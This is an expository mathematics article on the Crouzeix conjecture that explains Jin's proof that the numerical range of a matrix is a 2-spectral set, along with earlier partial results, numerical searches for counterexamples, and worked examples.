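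For a disk, m = 0. The reason is an orthogonality property in *Some Extensions of the Crouzeix-Palencia Result* (2017), by Caldwell, Greenbaum and Li: if κ > 1, then x∗Tx = 0. They observed it in numerical experiments, and Crouzeix supplied the proof. For |α| < 1, the function (f − α)/(1 − ᾱf) also has modulus at most 1, so putting A into it gives a matrix of norm at most κ. Applying that matrix to (I − ᾱT)x gives

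‖(T − αI)x‖² ≤ κ²‖(I − ᾱT)x‖².

Expanding both sides and using ‖Tx‖ = κ leaves

2(κ² − 1) Re(ᾱ x∗Tx) ≤ |α|²(κ⁴ − 1).

If we choose the phase of α so that ᾱ x∗Tx = |α||x∗Tx|, then divide by |α| and let α tend to 0, we get x∗Tx = 0.

On a disk, g is constant, so x∗(fg)(A)x is a multiple of x∗Tx and is therefore zero. This gives a new proof of Okubo and Ando's theorem that a disk containing W(A) is a 2-spectral set. Okubo and Ando originally showed that a matrix with numerical range in the unit disk has the form XCX⁻¹ with ‖C‖ ≤ 1 and ‖X‖·‖X⁻¹‖ ≤ 2, and then applied von Neumann's inequality to C.

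Weighted cyclic shifts are another family where m has the right sign. These d × d matrices send each basis vector to a multiple of its neighbour, in a cycle. Daeshik Choi proved the conjecture for them in 2013, and Crouzeix and Greenbaum (2025), in *A New Proof that the Numerical Range is a Complete 2-Spectral Set*, derived it from the sign of m. The numerical range of such a matrix is unchanged by a rotation through 360/d degrees. Let φ be the conformal map onto the disk with φ(0) = 0 and φ′(0) > 0. Some power φᵏ with k < d is then extremal. With β(z) = z/φ(z), a direct computation gives

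fg = 1 − (β(0)/β(z))ᵏ.

This depends only on zᵈ, which has the same value at all eigenvalues, so (fg)(A) is a multiple of I. After reducing to positive weights, Crouzeix and Greenbaum show that β increases along the positive real axis, so m ≥ 0. After subtracting a multiple of I, the case d = 2 covers every 2 × 2 matrix whose numerical range is not a disk. They also prove the complete version for the whole family.

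Crouzeix and Palencia had noted that their method gives 2 under a condition on f instead of A, namely that the values of f lie in a 90-degree sector with its vertex at 0. After a rotation, the sector is symmetric about the positive real axis. Then g, whose boundary values are averages of conjugates of f, takes values in the same sector, so fg has nonnegative real part. This doesn't help in the hard case, because the values of the extremal functions with κ > 1 cover the whole unit disk.

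### Other special cases

Some classes of matrices satisfy the conjecture for a different reason. If A = SΛS⁻¹ with Λ diagonal and ‖S‖·‖S⁻¹‖ ≤ 2, then ‖f(A)‖ is at most twice the maximum of |f| over the eigenvalues, which is stronger than the conjectured bound. Bickel and colleagues proved the same stronger bound for matrices of norm at most 1 whose eigenvalues are far enough apart in the hyperbolic geometry of the unit disk. This requirement becomes severe as the number of eigenvalues n grows. If the eigenvalues are evenly spaced on a circle around 0, the radius must exceed about 0.707 for n = 2 and 0.9995 for n = 100.

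Even for 3 × 3 matrices, the conjecture was proved only in special cases. In 2018, Glader, Kurula and Lindström proved it for tridiagonal 3 × 3 matrices with an elliptic numerical range centred at an eigenvalue. Crouzeix and Greenbaum explain that some of these matrices have the form XCX⁻¹ as in Okubo and Ando's argument, while the proof for others needed long algebraic calculations in Maxima and Mathematica. Crouzeix's argument for 3 × 3 matrices with A³ = 0 was partly numerical.

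### Searching for a counterexample

Greenbaum and Overton looked for a counterexample by computer. They minimised the Crouzeix ratio, the maximum of |p| on W(A) divided by ‖p(A)‖. The conjecture is that this ratio is never below 0.5. For each n from 3 to 8, they ran the optimisation method BFGS from 100 random starting points, varying a real n × n matrix and a polynomial of degree at most n − 1 together. Chebfun software traced the boundary of W(A) accurately at every step, about 500,000 times in all.

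None of the 600 runs went below 0.5. The lowest ratio agreed with 0.5 to fifteen digits for n = 3 and to six digits for n = 8. Almost all runs ended near 0.5 or near 1. W(A) was close to a disk in the runs that ended near 0.5 and shaped like an ice cream cone in those that ended near 1, with a corner at one eigenvalue, where |p| had its maximum.

The runs near 0.5 pointed to known matrices. For k > 2, one such matrix is the k × k matrix with entries √2, 1, …, 1, √2 just above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its numerical range is the unit disk, and its (k − 1)th power has a single nonzero entry, equal to 2. So p(z) = zᵏ⁻¹ attains the constant 2 for every size k > 2.

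This was good evidence for small matrices but weaker for larger ones. At n = 8, 70 percent of the runs ended at 1, compared with 1 percent at n = 3, so far fewer of them explored the region where the conjecture might fail. The limit on the degree also restricted the search, because a polynomial of degree n − 1 can reproduce any given f(A) but may have a larger maximum on W(A) than f does.

Caldwell and colleagues avoided this limit by optimising over Blaschke products. In every experiment on W(A), they found ‖f(A)‖ ≤ ‖f(A) + g(A)∗‖ for the best f. Proving this inequality would have settled the conjecture, but it is stronger than the conjecture, so it doesn't follow from a proof of the constant 2.

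### Below 1+√2, one shape at a time

The orthogonality x∗Tx = 0 also allows a modest improvement for every region. It lets us subtract any constant λ from g without changing m, since x∗(f(g − λ))(A)x = x∗(fg)(A)x. So |m| is at most the radius of the smallest disk that contains the values of g. Let a(Ω) be the largest such radius over all f with |f| ≤ 1. Then

κ ≤ 1 + √(1 + a(Ω)).

In a 2025 journal paper, Malman and colleagues call a(Ω) the analytic configuration constant and prove that a(Ω) < 1 for every bounded convex region with nonempty interior. For a disk, it is 0. The corresponding constant for real-valued functions, which goes back to Carl Neumann in the nineteenth century, equals 1 for triangles and convex quadrilaterals, so proving a(Ω) < 1 required a new argument.

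For an ellipse, they computed an explicit upper bound for a(Ω). The resulting spectral constant is about 2.19 for an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, and about 2.37 for one ten times as long as it is wide.

The constant for any fixed shape is therefore below 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414. The same is true for any fixed dimension N, because Crouzeix had shown that some N × N matrix attains the worst constant, and the bound for that matrix's numerical range is below 1 + √2. This argument doesn't give an explicit number. It also doesn't give a single constant below 1 + √2 for all dimensions, because a(Ω) comes arbitrarily close to 1 for thin quadrilaterals.

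O'Loughlin and Rani (2026), in *q-Numerical Ranges and Spectral Sets*, showed that the bound ‖2Φ(f)x‖ ≤ 2 can be improved unless the function f(γ)x on the boundary is close to a constant vector, in a distance weighted by the double-layer density. If s is that distance for an extremal pair, the 2 becomes 2√(1 − s²). For the matrix [1 2b; 0 −1] with b = 1, their estimate gives s ≥ 0.144, which lowers the 2 by about one percent. The guaranteed gain must tend to 0 as b grows, because the best constants for these matrices approach 2.

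### Negative signs and unused powers

The argument with extremal pairs would have proved the conjecture if m were never negative. However, Lorist and Schwenninger report that one can construct 3 × 3 matrices with m < 0 even when Ω is the interior of W(A). For 2 × 2 matrices, m is negative only when Ω is larger than W(A).

A 2 × 2 case is easy to work out. Let Ω be the ellipse traced by e^{it} + δe^{−it} with a small δ > 0, and let

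A = [i/2 1; 0 −i/2].

W(A) is an upright ellipse with semi-axes ½ and about 0.71, so it fits inside Ω. For small δ, the extremal f is close to z and its companion g is close to δz. Their product fg is close to δz², which is −δ/4 at both eigenvalues, so m is about −δ/4. The inequality κ ≤ 1 + √(1 − m) then gives a bound slightly above 2, although the norm of f(A) is about 1.21. In this example ‖f(A) + g(A)∗‖ is smaller than ‖f(A)‖, so the inequality that Caldwell and colleagues observed on W(A) can fail on larger regions.

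The derivations of 1 + √2 apply the integral identity to f alone. But the powers f², f³, … also have modulus at most 1, and each has its own companion function gₙ:

2Φ(fⁿ) = Tⁿ + gₙ(A)∗.

Bounding each power separately gives ‖Tⁿ‖ ≤ 1 + √2 for all n, which restricts ‖T‖ no more than the case n = 1 does. A better bound requires using the identities together, which share the same positive map Φ and have left-hand sides involving powers of a single function. Jin's function H(w) combines all the identities.

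## The new step: sampling that cancels the unknown term

Take a matrix B with distinct eigenvalues β₁, …, βₙ, a smooth convex region Ω containing W(B), and a function f, holomorphic near the closed region, with |f| ≤ 1 there. Let T = f(B), and let gₖ be the companion function of the power fᵏ, so that

2Φ(fᵏ) = Tᵏ + gₖ(B)∗ for k = 1, 2, 3, ….

Jin multiplies the k-th identity by wᵏ, where w is a complex number with |w| < 1, adds up the results, and then adds the identity matrix I. The real part of this sum is positive semidefinite for every such w. The companions appear in the sum in a fixed pattern, so they cancel in a suitable combination of its values.

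### One function for all the powers

For a fixed w in the unit disk, consider the function

c = (1 + wf)/(1 − wf)

on the boundary curve. The denominator is never zero, because |wf| ≤ |w| < 1. Jin defines H(w) = Φ(c), a matrix that depends on w.

The geometric series gives

c = 1 + 2wf + 2w²f² + 2w³f³ + ….

If |w| ≤ r < 1, the terms after the N-th add up to at most 2rᴺ⁺¹/(1 − r) at every point of the curve. Since ‖Φ(φ)‖ never exceeds the maximum of |φ|, we may apply Φ term by term:

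H(w) = I + 2wΦ(f) + 2w²Φ(f²) + ….

So H is analytic in w, its value at w = 0 is Φ(1) = I, and its coefficients contain Φ(fᵏ) for every k.

For the real part, write z = wf. Multiplying the numerator and denominator of (1 + z)/(1 − z) by the conjugate of 1 − z gives

Re c = (1 − |z|²)/|1 − z|² ≥ 0.

The Cayley transform z ↦ (1 + z)/(1 − z) maps the unit disk onto the right half-plane, so it turns the assumption |f| ≤ 1 into the condition that a real part is nonnegative. Φ preserves nonnegativity, so Re H(w) = Φ(Re c) ⪰ 0.

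This condition on H restricts all the matrices Φ(fᵏ) jointly. The 1 × 1 case shows how much that adds to the separate bounds ‖Φ(fᵏ)‖ ≤ 1. Suppose Φ(f) = a₁ and Φ(f²) = a₂ are numbers. A function 1 + 2a₁w + 2a₂w² + … with nonnegative real part on the disk must satisfy

|a₂ − a₁²| ≤ 1 − |a₁|².

The values a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1 satisfy the separate bounds because both have modulus 1, but they violate the joint condition, which requires a₂ = 1 whenever a₁ = 1.

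### Where the companions sit

Now put the integral identities into the series for H. The powers of T add up to a geometric series:

H(w) = (I − wT)⁻¹ + wg₁(B)∗ + w²g₂(B)∗ + ….

Both parts converge. If the columns of S are eigenvectors of B, then B = S · diag(β₁, …, βₙ) · S⁻¹ and T = SΛS⁻¹, where Λ is diagonal with entries λᵢ = f(βᵢ). Each βᵢ lies in Ω, so |λᵢ| ≤ 1, and every power of T has norm at most ‖S‖·‖S⁻¹‖. This factor needs care when taking limits, but the proof uses it here only to show that a series converges, and no later estimate contains it.

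The remainder H(w) − (I − wT)⁻¹ lies in the algebra generated by B∗, which consists of all polynomials in B∗. Because the βᵢ are distinct, for each k there is a polynomial pₖ that takes the value gₖ(βᵢ) at each βᵢ. Then pₖ(B) = gₖ(B), so gₖ(B)∗ is a polynomial in B∗. The sum of the series is also a polynomial in B∗, because these polynomials form a finite-dimensional space, which is closed under limits.

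In the eigenbasis this is more concrete. Taking the adjoint of gₖ(B) = S · diag(gₖ(βᵢ)) · S⁻¹ puts (S⁻¹)∗ on the left and S∗ on the right, with the conjugates of the gₖ(βᵢ) between them. Therefore

H(w) − (I − wT)⁻¹ = (S⁻¹)∗ Ψ(w) S∗,

where Ψ(w) is the diagonal matrix whose i-th entry ψᵢ(w) is the sum of wᵏ times the conjugate of gₖ(βᵢ), over k ≥ 1. The conjugation applies to the companion's value and leaves w alone, so ψᵢ is analytic. Since the sum starts at k = 1, Ψ(0) = 0.

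Multiply by S∗ on the left and by S on the right, and let G = S∗S. The factors S∗ and (S⁻¹)∗ cancel, which leaves

S∗H(w)S = G(I − wΛ)⁻¹ + Ψ(w)G.

G is positive definite, and its entries are the inner products of the eigenvectors. In the first term the diagonal matrix stands to the right of G, and in the second it stands to the left. Entry by entry,

(S∗H(w)S)ᵢⱼ = Gᵢⱼ/(1 − wλⱼ) + ψᵢ(w)Gᵢⱼ.

The unknown function ψᵢ occurs only in row i, where it multiplies a row of G. The cancellation depends on this pattern.

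For the unit disk, Ψ has an explicit formula. There gₖ is constant and equal to the complex conjugate of f(0)ᵏ, so every ψᵢ(w) equals wf(0)/(1 − wf(0)). On the ellipse traced by e^{it} + δe^{−it}, the companion of z is δz and that of z² is δ²z² + 2δ(1 − δ²), so the entries of Ψ differ between eigenvalues. A general convex region has no such formula, but Jin's proof doesn't need one.

Ψ is the only obstacle, because the conjecture would follow if Ψ were zero. H(w) would then equal (I − wT)⁻¹, and a congruence would turn Re (I − wT)⁻¹ ⪰ 0 into Re (I − wT) ⪰ 0. For every unit vector y and every w in the disk, the real part of w · y∗Ty would be at most 1, so W(T) would lie in the closed unit disk. Splitting T into Re T and T − Re T, as in the direct estimate for the ellipse, would then give ‖T‖ ≤ 2.

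From here on, the region, its boundary curve and the density no longer matter. The completion theorem in *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* assumes only the following: B has distinct eigenvalues, T is diagonal in the same eigenbasis with |λᵢ| ≤ 1, and some analytic H on the unit disk has H(0) = I, Re H(w) ⪰ 0, and H(w) − (I − wT)⁻¹ in the algebra generated by B∗. The conclusion is ‖T‖ ≤ 2. (Jin states it for other masses as well.)

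### Why B needs distinct eigenvalues and T does not

If B has no eigenbasis, the correction need not be diagonal. For example, when J = [0 1; 0 0], the adjoint of g(J) = g(0)I + g′(0)J has a nonzero off-diagonal entry whenever g′(0) ≠ 0. Distinct eigenvalues prevent this because they guarantee an eigenbasis. The calculation also works when B has repeated eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors, since it only requires the correction to be diagonal.

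Two eigenvalues of T coincide whenever f takes the same value at two eigenvalues of B, and a condition on B alone can't exclude this. This isn't a problem, because the formula for S∗H(w)S doesn't divide by any difference of the λᵢ.

It does explain why the condition on H mentions B∗ instead of T∗. On the ellipse above, take f to be a small multiple of z² − z, and suppose 0 and 1 are among the eigenvalues of B. Then f is zero at both. Before scaling, the companion of z² − z is

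δ²z² − δz + 2δ(1 − δ²),

whose values at 0 and 1 differ by δ − δ². A function of T∗ has to treat the two eigenvalues alike, and the companion term doesn't. Requiring the correction to be a function of T∗ would therefore exclude cases that the theorem has to cover.

### The Herglotz kernel

The condition Re H(w) ⪰ 0 concerns one point w at a time. To combine values of H at different points, Jin uses the Herglotz kernel, a matrix that depends on two points w and z of the unit disk:

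L(w, z) = (H(w) + H(z)∗)/(1 − wz̄).

The lemma is that this kernel is positive. For any finite list of points w₀, …, wₘ in the disk and vectors ξ₀, …, ξₘ,

Σᵢ,ⱼ ξᵢ∗ L(wᵢ, wⱼ) ξⱼ ≥ 0.

With a single point, the sum is 2/(1 − |w|²) times ξ∗(Re H(w))ξ, which gives back the original condition. Two points already give more. Suppose H is a scalar function with H(0) = 1, and let h = H(w). The kernel values for the points 0 and w form the matrix

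[2 1 + h̄; 1 + h 2 Re h/(1 − |w|²)].

This matrix is positive semidefinite, so its determinant is nonnegative, and rearranging gives |h − 1| ≤ |w| · |h + 1|. This is Schwarz's lemma for the function (H − 1)/(H + 1). At w = ½, the two-point inequality restricts a positive h to the interval from ⅓ to 3, whereas the condition Re h ≥ 0 alone allows any positive h.

To prove the lemma, combine the vectors into one function on the unit circle,

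η(ζ) = Σⱼ ξⱼ/(1 − w̄ⱼζ), |ζ| = 1.

For a fixed r < 1, the proof averages η(ζ)∗ · 2 Re H(rζ) · η(ζ) over the circle. The average is nonnegative because the expression is nonnegative at every ζ. The remaining step is to compute the average in a second way.

Write 2 Re H as H + H∗ and look at the contribution of H for one pair i, j. It is the average of F(ζ)/(1 − wᵢζ̄), where

F(ζ) = ξᵢ∗H(rζ)ξⱼ/(1 − w̄ⱼζ).

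F is analytic on the closed disk, so F(ζ) = a₀ + a₁ζ + a₂ζ² + …. The other factor is 1 + wᵢζ̄ + wᵢ²ζ̄² + …. Over the circle, the average of a power of ζ times a power of ζ̄ is 1 if the exponents agree and 0 otherwise. What remains is

a₀ + a₁wᵢ + a₂wᵢ² + … = F(wᵢ) = ξᵢ∗H(rwᵢ)ξⱼ/(1 − wᵢw̄ⱼ).

In the same way, the part with H∗ gives ξᵢ∗H(rwⱼ)∗ξⱼ/(1 − wᵢw̄ⱼ). Adding the two parts and summing over i and j gives the sum in the lemma, except that H is evaluated at rwᵢ and rwⱼ. Letting r tend to 1 completes the proof. We need to start with r < 1 because H may not be defined on the circle.

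Åhag, Czyż and Virtanen (2026), in *The Complete Crouzeix Conjecture in Dimension Three and the Clouâtre-Ostermann-Ransford Conjecture*, give a second proof for the H built from the double-layer integral, using algebra alone. At a boundary point where f has the value α, the function c contributes to the kernel the scalar factor

2/((1 − wα)(1 − z̄ᾱ)) · (1 + (1 − |α|²)(wz̄ + w²z̄² + …)).

Since |α| ≤ 1, this is a sum of terms h(w) times the conjugate of h(z), with nonnegative coefficients. Multiplying one such term by the density D at that boundary point, inserting the points and vectors, and summing gives y∗Dy, where y is the sum of the ξⱼ, each multiplied by the conjugate of h(wⱼ). This is nonnegative because D is positive semidefinite, and it remains nonnegative after integrating along the curve.

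A third view comes from Badea, O'Loughlin and Virtanen (2026), in *On the abstract approach to spectral constants*. They apply a theorem of Herglotz and Naimark, by which there are a larger Hilbert space, a length-preserving map V into it, and a unitary operator U on it with

Φ(fᵏ) = V∗(U∗)ᵏV for every k ≥ 1.

In these terms the sum in the lemma is twice the squared length of the vector Σⱼ (I − w̄ⱼU)⁻¹Vξⱼ, so it can't be negative. The theorem represents all the Φ(fᵏ) by powers of a single operator on the larger space, even though Φ isn't multiplicative.

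### The sample points and the cancellation

The lemma holds for any points and any vectors, so we can replace each vector ξᵢ by Sξᵢ. This changes H(w) in the kernel to S∗H(w)S, which lets us work with the formula in which ψᵢ occupies row i.

Let e₁, …, eₙ be the standard basis vectors, and let u = (u₁, …, uₙ) be an arbitrary vector. Jin's choice has n + 1 samples:

- For each i from 1 to n, the point wᵢ = λ̄ᵢ/2 with the vector uᵢeᵢ.
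- The point 0 with a vector v, still to be chosen.

All the points lie in the disk, since |wᵢ| ≤ ½. The vector uᵢeᵢ selects row i of S∗H(wᵢ)S, so only ψᵢ of the n unknown functions matters at wᵢ. Using a general vector at each point would bring in the values of all n functions, giving n² unknown numbers in total. This choice leaves n unknown numbers, ψ₁(w₁), …, ψₙ(wₙ).

Now collect everything that ψᵢ(wᵢ) multiplies. Pairing wᵢ with wⱼ gives the term

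ūᵢ ψᵢ(wᵢ) Gᵢⱼ uⱼ/(1 − wᵢw̄ⱼ), where wᵢw̄ⱼ = λ̄ᵢλⱼ/4.

This suggests defining the matrix P by

Pᵢⱼ = Gᵢⱼ/(1 − λ̄ᵢλⱼ/4).

Summing over j then gives ūᵢψᵢ(wᵢ)(Pu)ᵢ. Pairing wᵢ with the origin makes the denominator 1 and gives ūᵢψᵢ(wᵢ)(Gv)ᵢ. At the origin itself Ψ is zero, so the extra sample brings in no unknown of its own. The H∗ half of the kernel contributes the complex conjugates of these terms. Altogether the unknown part of the sum is

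2 Re Σᵢ ūᵢ ψᵢ(wᵢ) (Gv + Pu)ᵢ.

Choose v = −G⁻¹Pu. Then Gv + Pu = 0, and every unknown value has the coefficient zero.

A suitable choice of v removes all n coefficients because v has n free components and G is invertible. The extra sample is at the origin because Ψ is known there. At any other point, it would add unknown values of Ψ.

Repeated eigenvalues of T need no separate treatment. If λ₁ = λ₂, then w₁ = w₂, but the vectors u₁e₁ and u₂e₂ still select different rows, and the lemma permits repeated points. If some λᵢ is 0, its sample point is the origin, where ψᵢ is zero anyway.

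The cancellation works for any points wᵢ in the disk, provided one defines P with wᵢw̄ⱼ in place of λ̄ᵢλⱼ/4 and chooses v by the same formula. The conjugate eigenvalues are useful because they make wᵢλⱼ = λ̄ᵢλⱼ/2 in the known terms. The denominators then contain only the products λ̄ᵢλⱼ, which also appear when one writes (Tᵏ)∗Tᵏ in the eigenbasis. The scale ½ matters for the final constant.

The smallest case lets one watch the cancellation. Let n = 1 and f = 1, so T = G = λ₁ = 1 and w₁ = ½. Here H(w) = (1 + w)/(1 − w), so H(½) = 3. Of this, (1 − ½)⁻¹ = 2 is the known part and ψ₁(½) = 1 the correction. With u = 1, P = 4/3 and v = −4/3, the sum has three parts:

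- The sample at ½ paired with itself gives 2 · 3/(1 − ¼) = 8.
- The two pairings of ½ with the origin give 2 · (3 + 1) · (−4/3) = −32/3.
- The origin paired with itself gives 2 · (4/3)² = 32/9.

The total is 8/9. If the correction had been some other real number p, the first part would be 8(2 + p)/3 and the second would be −8(3 + p)/3. Their sum is −8/3 for every p, so the total is still 8/9.

### Without the sample at the origin

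Suppose we leave out the origin and keep the other n samples. The known part of the kernel sum is then u∗Mu, where

Mᵢⱼ = 2Gᵢⱼ/((1 − λ̄ᵢλⱼ/2)(1 − λ̄ᵢλⱼ/4)),

and the inequality reads

u∗Mu + 2 Re Σᵢ ūᵢ ψᵢ(wᵢ) (Pu)ᵢ ≥ 0.

No nonzero choice of u can remove the unknown values. Removing them would require ūᵢ(Pu)ᵢ = 0 for every i, and adding these equations gives u∗Pu = 0. But P is positive definite. To see why, expand 1/(1 − λ̄ᵢλⱼ/4) in powers of λ̄ᵢλⱼ. The matrix with entries Gᵢⱼ(λ̄ᵢλⱼ)ᵏ is (Λᵏ)∗GΛᵏ, which is positive semidefinite, and for k = 0 it is G. So u∗Pu = 0 only for u = 0.

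The hypotheses of the completion theorem put no explicit bound on the numbers ψᵢ(wᵢ). In the application to the numerical range, Crouzeix and Palencia's estimate |gₖ| ≤ 1 gives the bound |ψᵢ(wᵢ)| ≤ ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. Even with this bound, the inequality implies nothing about ‖T‖. M also has an expansion in powers of λ̄ᵢλⱼ with positive coefficients, so it is positive definite for every T with |λᵢ| ≤ 1. If all the ψᵢ(wᵢ) were zero, the inequality would therefore hold no matter how large ‖T‖ is.

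One candidate is T = [−1 2t; 0 1] with t = 10, which has norm about 20.05. Its unit eigenvectors have inner product g = t/√(1 + t²), about 0.995. M has diagonal entries 16/3 and off-diagonal entries 16g/15, so its eigenvalues are about 4.27 and 6.39. Both are positive, and the samples at w₁ and w₂ don't exclude this T.

The extra sample removes the unknown values, and its pairings with the other samples supply negative terms that become too large when T is large.

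### What survives

With v = −G⁻¹Pu the unknown part is gone, and only the term G(I − wΛ)⁻¹ contributes. Define Q like P, but with ½ in place of ¼:

Qᵢⱼ = Gᵢⱼ/(1 − λ̄ᵢλⱼ/2).

Both P and Q are Hermitian. There are three kinds of pairing to compute.

For wᵢ and wⱼ, the entry in row i and column j of G(I − wᵢΛ)⁻¹ is Gᵢⱼ/(1 − wᵢλⱼ), which is Qᵢⱼ. The adjoint of G(I − wⱼΛ)⁻¹ has the same entry there, since w̄ⱼλ̄ᵢ is also λ̄ᵢλⱼ/2. Dividing the sum 2Qᵢⱼ by 1 − λ̄ᵢλⱼ/4 gives the matrix M above. With x = λ̄ᵢλⱼ, partial fractions split the product in its denominator:

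1/((1 − x/2)(1 − x/4)) = 2/(1 − x/2) − 1/(1 − x/4).

The right side has numerator 2(1 − x/4) − (1 − x/2) = 1 over the common denominator, which confirms the equation. Hence M = 4Q − 2P.

For wᵢ and the origin, the first matrix again contributes Q and the adjoint of G(I − 0)⁻¹ contributes G, so the pairing gives u∗(G + Q)v. The opposite order gives v∗(G + Q)u. Pairing the origin with itself gives 2v∗Gv.

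The lemma therefore states that

u∗(4Q − 2P)u + u∗(G + Q)v + v∗(G + Q)u + 2v∗Gv ≥ 0.

Substituting v = −G⁻¹Pu turns the second term into −u∗Pu − u∗QG⁻¹Pu and the third into −u∗Pu − u∗PG⁻¹Qu. The last term becomes 2u∗PG⁻¹Pu. Since u was arbitrary, this is a matrix inequality:

4Q − 4P − QG⁻¹P − PG⁻¹Q + 2PG⁻¹P ⪰ 0.

Now let Y = Q − P and replace Q by P + Y. The first two terms become 4Y. The products QG⁻¹P and PG⁻¹Q each contain one copy of PG⁻¹P, and the final term cancels both. What is left is

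4Y − YG⁻¹P − PG⁻¹Y ⪰ 0.

The paper by Åhag, Virtanen and Czyż is an independent check on this algebra. They carry out the same sampling for several functions at once, with points in a higher-dimensional ball. For a single function and the scale ½, their blocks are 2P + 4Y, G + Q and 2G, which agree with the ones here, and they get the same inequality.

In the 1 × 1 example, P = 4/3, Q = 2 and Y = 2/3, so the left side is 8/3 − 16/9 = 8/9, the same number we found by adding up the samples directly.

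The inequality does not contain Ψ or anything else that depends on the companions. G, P and Y depend only on the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of T. Y is positive semidefinite because the coefficients in the expansion of Q are at least as large as those in the expansion of P. The negative terms therefore cannot outweigh 4Y, which limits how large P can be relative to G.

The candidate T = [−1 2t; 0 1] with t = 10 violates this limit. Its matrices G, P and Y all have (1, −1) as an eigenvector, with eigenvalues of about 0.005, 0.537 and 0.799. For this eigenvector, the left side has the eigenvalue 0.799 · (4 − 2 · 0.537/0.005), which is about −170 when computed from unrounded values. So no function H with the required properties exists for this T, whatever its correction term is.

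## From the remaining inequality to a bound for every matrix

The sampling step ends with the inequality

4Y − YG⁻¹P − PG⁻¹Y ⪰ 0,

where P and Q have the entries Gᵢⱼ/(1 − λ̄ᵢλⱼ/4) and Gᵢⱼ/(1 − λ̄ᵢλⱼ/2), and Y = Q − P. The norm of T does not appear in it, but the inverse of G = S∗S does, and G⁻¹ is enormous when two eigenvectors are almost parallel. An estimate that kept G⁻¹ would be useless for matrices close to J = [0 1; 0 0], which are the ones that need the constant 2. Fortunately a change of coordinates removes G completely and turns P and Q into sums of powers of T.

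### Two weighted sums of powers

Multiply the inequality by (S⁻¹)∗ on the left and by S⁻¹ on the right. This is a congruence, so the result is again positive semidefinite. Put

P̂ = (S⁻¹)∗PS⁻¹,

and define Q̂ and Ŷ in the same way. Since G⁻¹ = S⁻¹(S⁻¹)∗, the product YG⁻¹P turns into ŶP̂, and the inequality becomes

4Ŷ − ŶP̂ − P̂Ŷ ⪰ 0.

To see what P̂ is, recall that P is the sum of the matrices (Λᵏ)∗GΛᵏ with the weights 1/4ᵏ. The congruence takes each of them to

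(S⁻¹)∗(Λᵏ)∗S∗ · SΛᵏS⁻¹ = (Tᵏ)∗Tᵏ,

because SΛᵏS⁻¹ = Tᵏ. The same calculation works for Q with the weights 1/2ᵏ. Therefore

P̂ = I + (1/4) T∗T + (1/16) (T²)∗T² + …,

Q̂ = I + (1/2) T∗T + (1/4) (T²)∗T² + ….

These are the two weighted Gramians. A Gramian is a matrix whose quadratic form adds up squared lengths, and here

x∗P̂x = ‖x‖² + ‖Tx‖²/4 + ‖T²x‖²/16 + ….

So P̂ measures the lengths of the vectors x, Tx, T²x, …, with decreasing weights. Both series converge because the powers of T are bounded, as in the construction of H.

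*The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* uses G^(−1/2), the inverse of the positive square root of G, where we used S⁻¹, and gets the same sums for the matrix T̃ = G^(1/2)ΛG^(−1/2) instead of T. The matrix U = SG^(−1/2) is unitary, because U∗U = G^(−1/2)GG^(−1/2) = I, and T = UT̃U∗. So T and T̃ differ only by a change of orthonormal basis and have the same norm, and a reader can follow either version.

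### The eigenvector test

The bound P̂ ⪯ 2I is correct, but we cannot derive it just by cancelling Ŷ in 4Ŷ ⪰ ŶP̂ + P̂Ŷ, since matrices do not permit this cancellation in general. XZ + ZX can fail to be positive semidefinite even if X and Z both are. For X = [1 0; 0 0] and Z = [1 1; 1 1], it is [2 1; 1 0], which has determinant −1.

Jin avoids the difficulty by testing the inequality on an eigenvector of P̂, where P̂ acts as a number. Let e be a vector of length one with P̂e = αe, and let y = e∗Ŷe. Since P̂ is Hermitian, e∗ŶP̂e and e∗P̂Ŷe are both equal to αy. The inequality becomes 4y − 2αy ≥ 0, or

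(2 − α)y ≥ 0.

If y is positive, then α ≤ 2. If y were zero, we would learn nothing about α, so we need a lower bound for y. It comes from comparing the two series. In Ŷ = Q̂ − P̂ the constant terms cancel, and the coefficient of (Tᵏ)∗Tᵏ is

1/2ᵏ − 1/4ᵏ = (2ᵏ − 1)/4ᵏ,

which is at least 1/4ᵏ for every k ≥ 1. Term by term, then,

Ŷ ⪰ P̂ − I.

At the eigenvector this means y ≥ α − 1. Since P̂ ⪰ I, every eigenvalue α is at least 1. If α = 1 there is nothing to prove, and if α > 1 then y > 0 and the test applies. So all eigenvalues of P̂ lie between 1 and 2, which for a Hermitian matrix means

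I ⪯ P̂ ⪯ 2I.

Now drop all terms of P̂ after the second. They are positive semidefinite, so

(1/4) T∗T ⪯ P̂ − I ⪯ I.

Thus T∗T ⪯ 4I, and ‖T‖ ≤ 2. This proves the completion theorem for the case that the numerical range needs.

The bound P̂ ⪯ 2I contains more than the bound on the norm. For every x of length one it gives

‖Tx‖²/4 + ‖T²x‖²/16 + ‖T³x‖²/64 + … ≤ 1.

If T stretches x by a factor of 2, the first term alone reaches the bound, so T²x must be 0. For example, the matrix 2J sends (0, 1) to (2, 0), and then sends (2, 0) to zero. A matrix that keeps stretching the same vector must stretch it by a factor of less than 2 each time. If ‖Tx‖ = 1.8, for instance, the first term is 0.81 and ‖T²x‖ is at most about 1.74.

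### Why the scale is ½

Jin samples at half the conjugate eigenvalues. The unknown correction cancels for any sample points in the disk, so the factor ½ must matter in another step. Jin remarks that one scale produces both sets of weights. The difference between the weights bounds P̂, and the term with T∗T then gives the constant. Jin does not work out what other scales would give when the density has mass 2I, but this can be found by repeating the steps in a short calculation.

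Let the sample points be sλ̄ᵢ for some s between 0 and 1. The weights in the two Gramians are then powers of s² and s instead of ¼ and ½. With x = λ̄ᵢλⱼ, the partial fractions become

1/((1 − sx)(1 − s²x)) = (1/(1 − s)) · (1/(1 − sx) − s/(1 − s²x)).

The pairings with the origin keep their form, and everything cancels as before except for a changed coefficient in front:

(2/(1 − s)) Ŷ − ŶP̂ − P̂Ŷ ⪰ 0.

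For s = ½ the coefficient is 4. The coefficients sᵏ − s²ᵏ of Ŷ are positive for every k ≥ 1, so y > 0 whenever α > 1, and the eigenvector test gives α ≤ 1/(1 − s). The term with k = 1 now carries the weight s²:

s² T∗T ⪯ P̂ − I ⪯ (s/(1 − s)) I.

Dividing by s² leaves

‖T‖² ≤ 1/(s(1 − s)).

The product s(1 − s) is largest at s = ½, where it is ¼, so this scale gives the smallest bound.

| Scale s | Largest possible eigenvalue of P̂ | Bound on ‖T‖ |
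|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| 1/4 | 1.33 | 2.31 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 2.12 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
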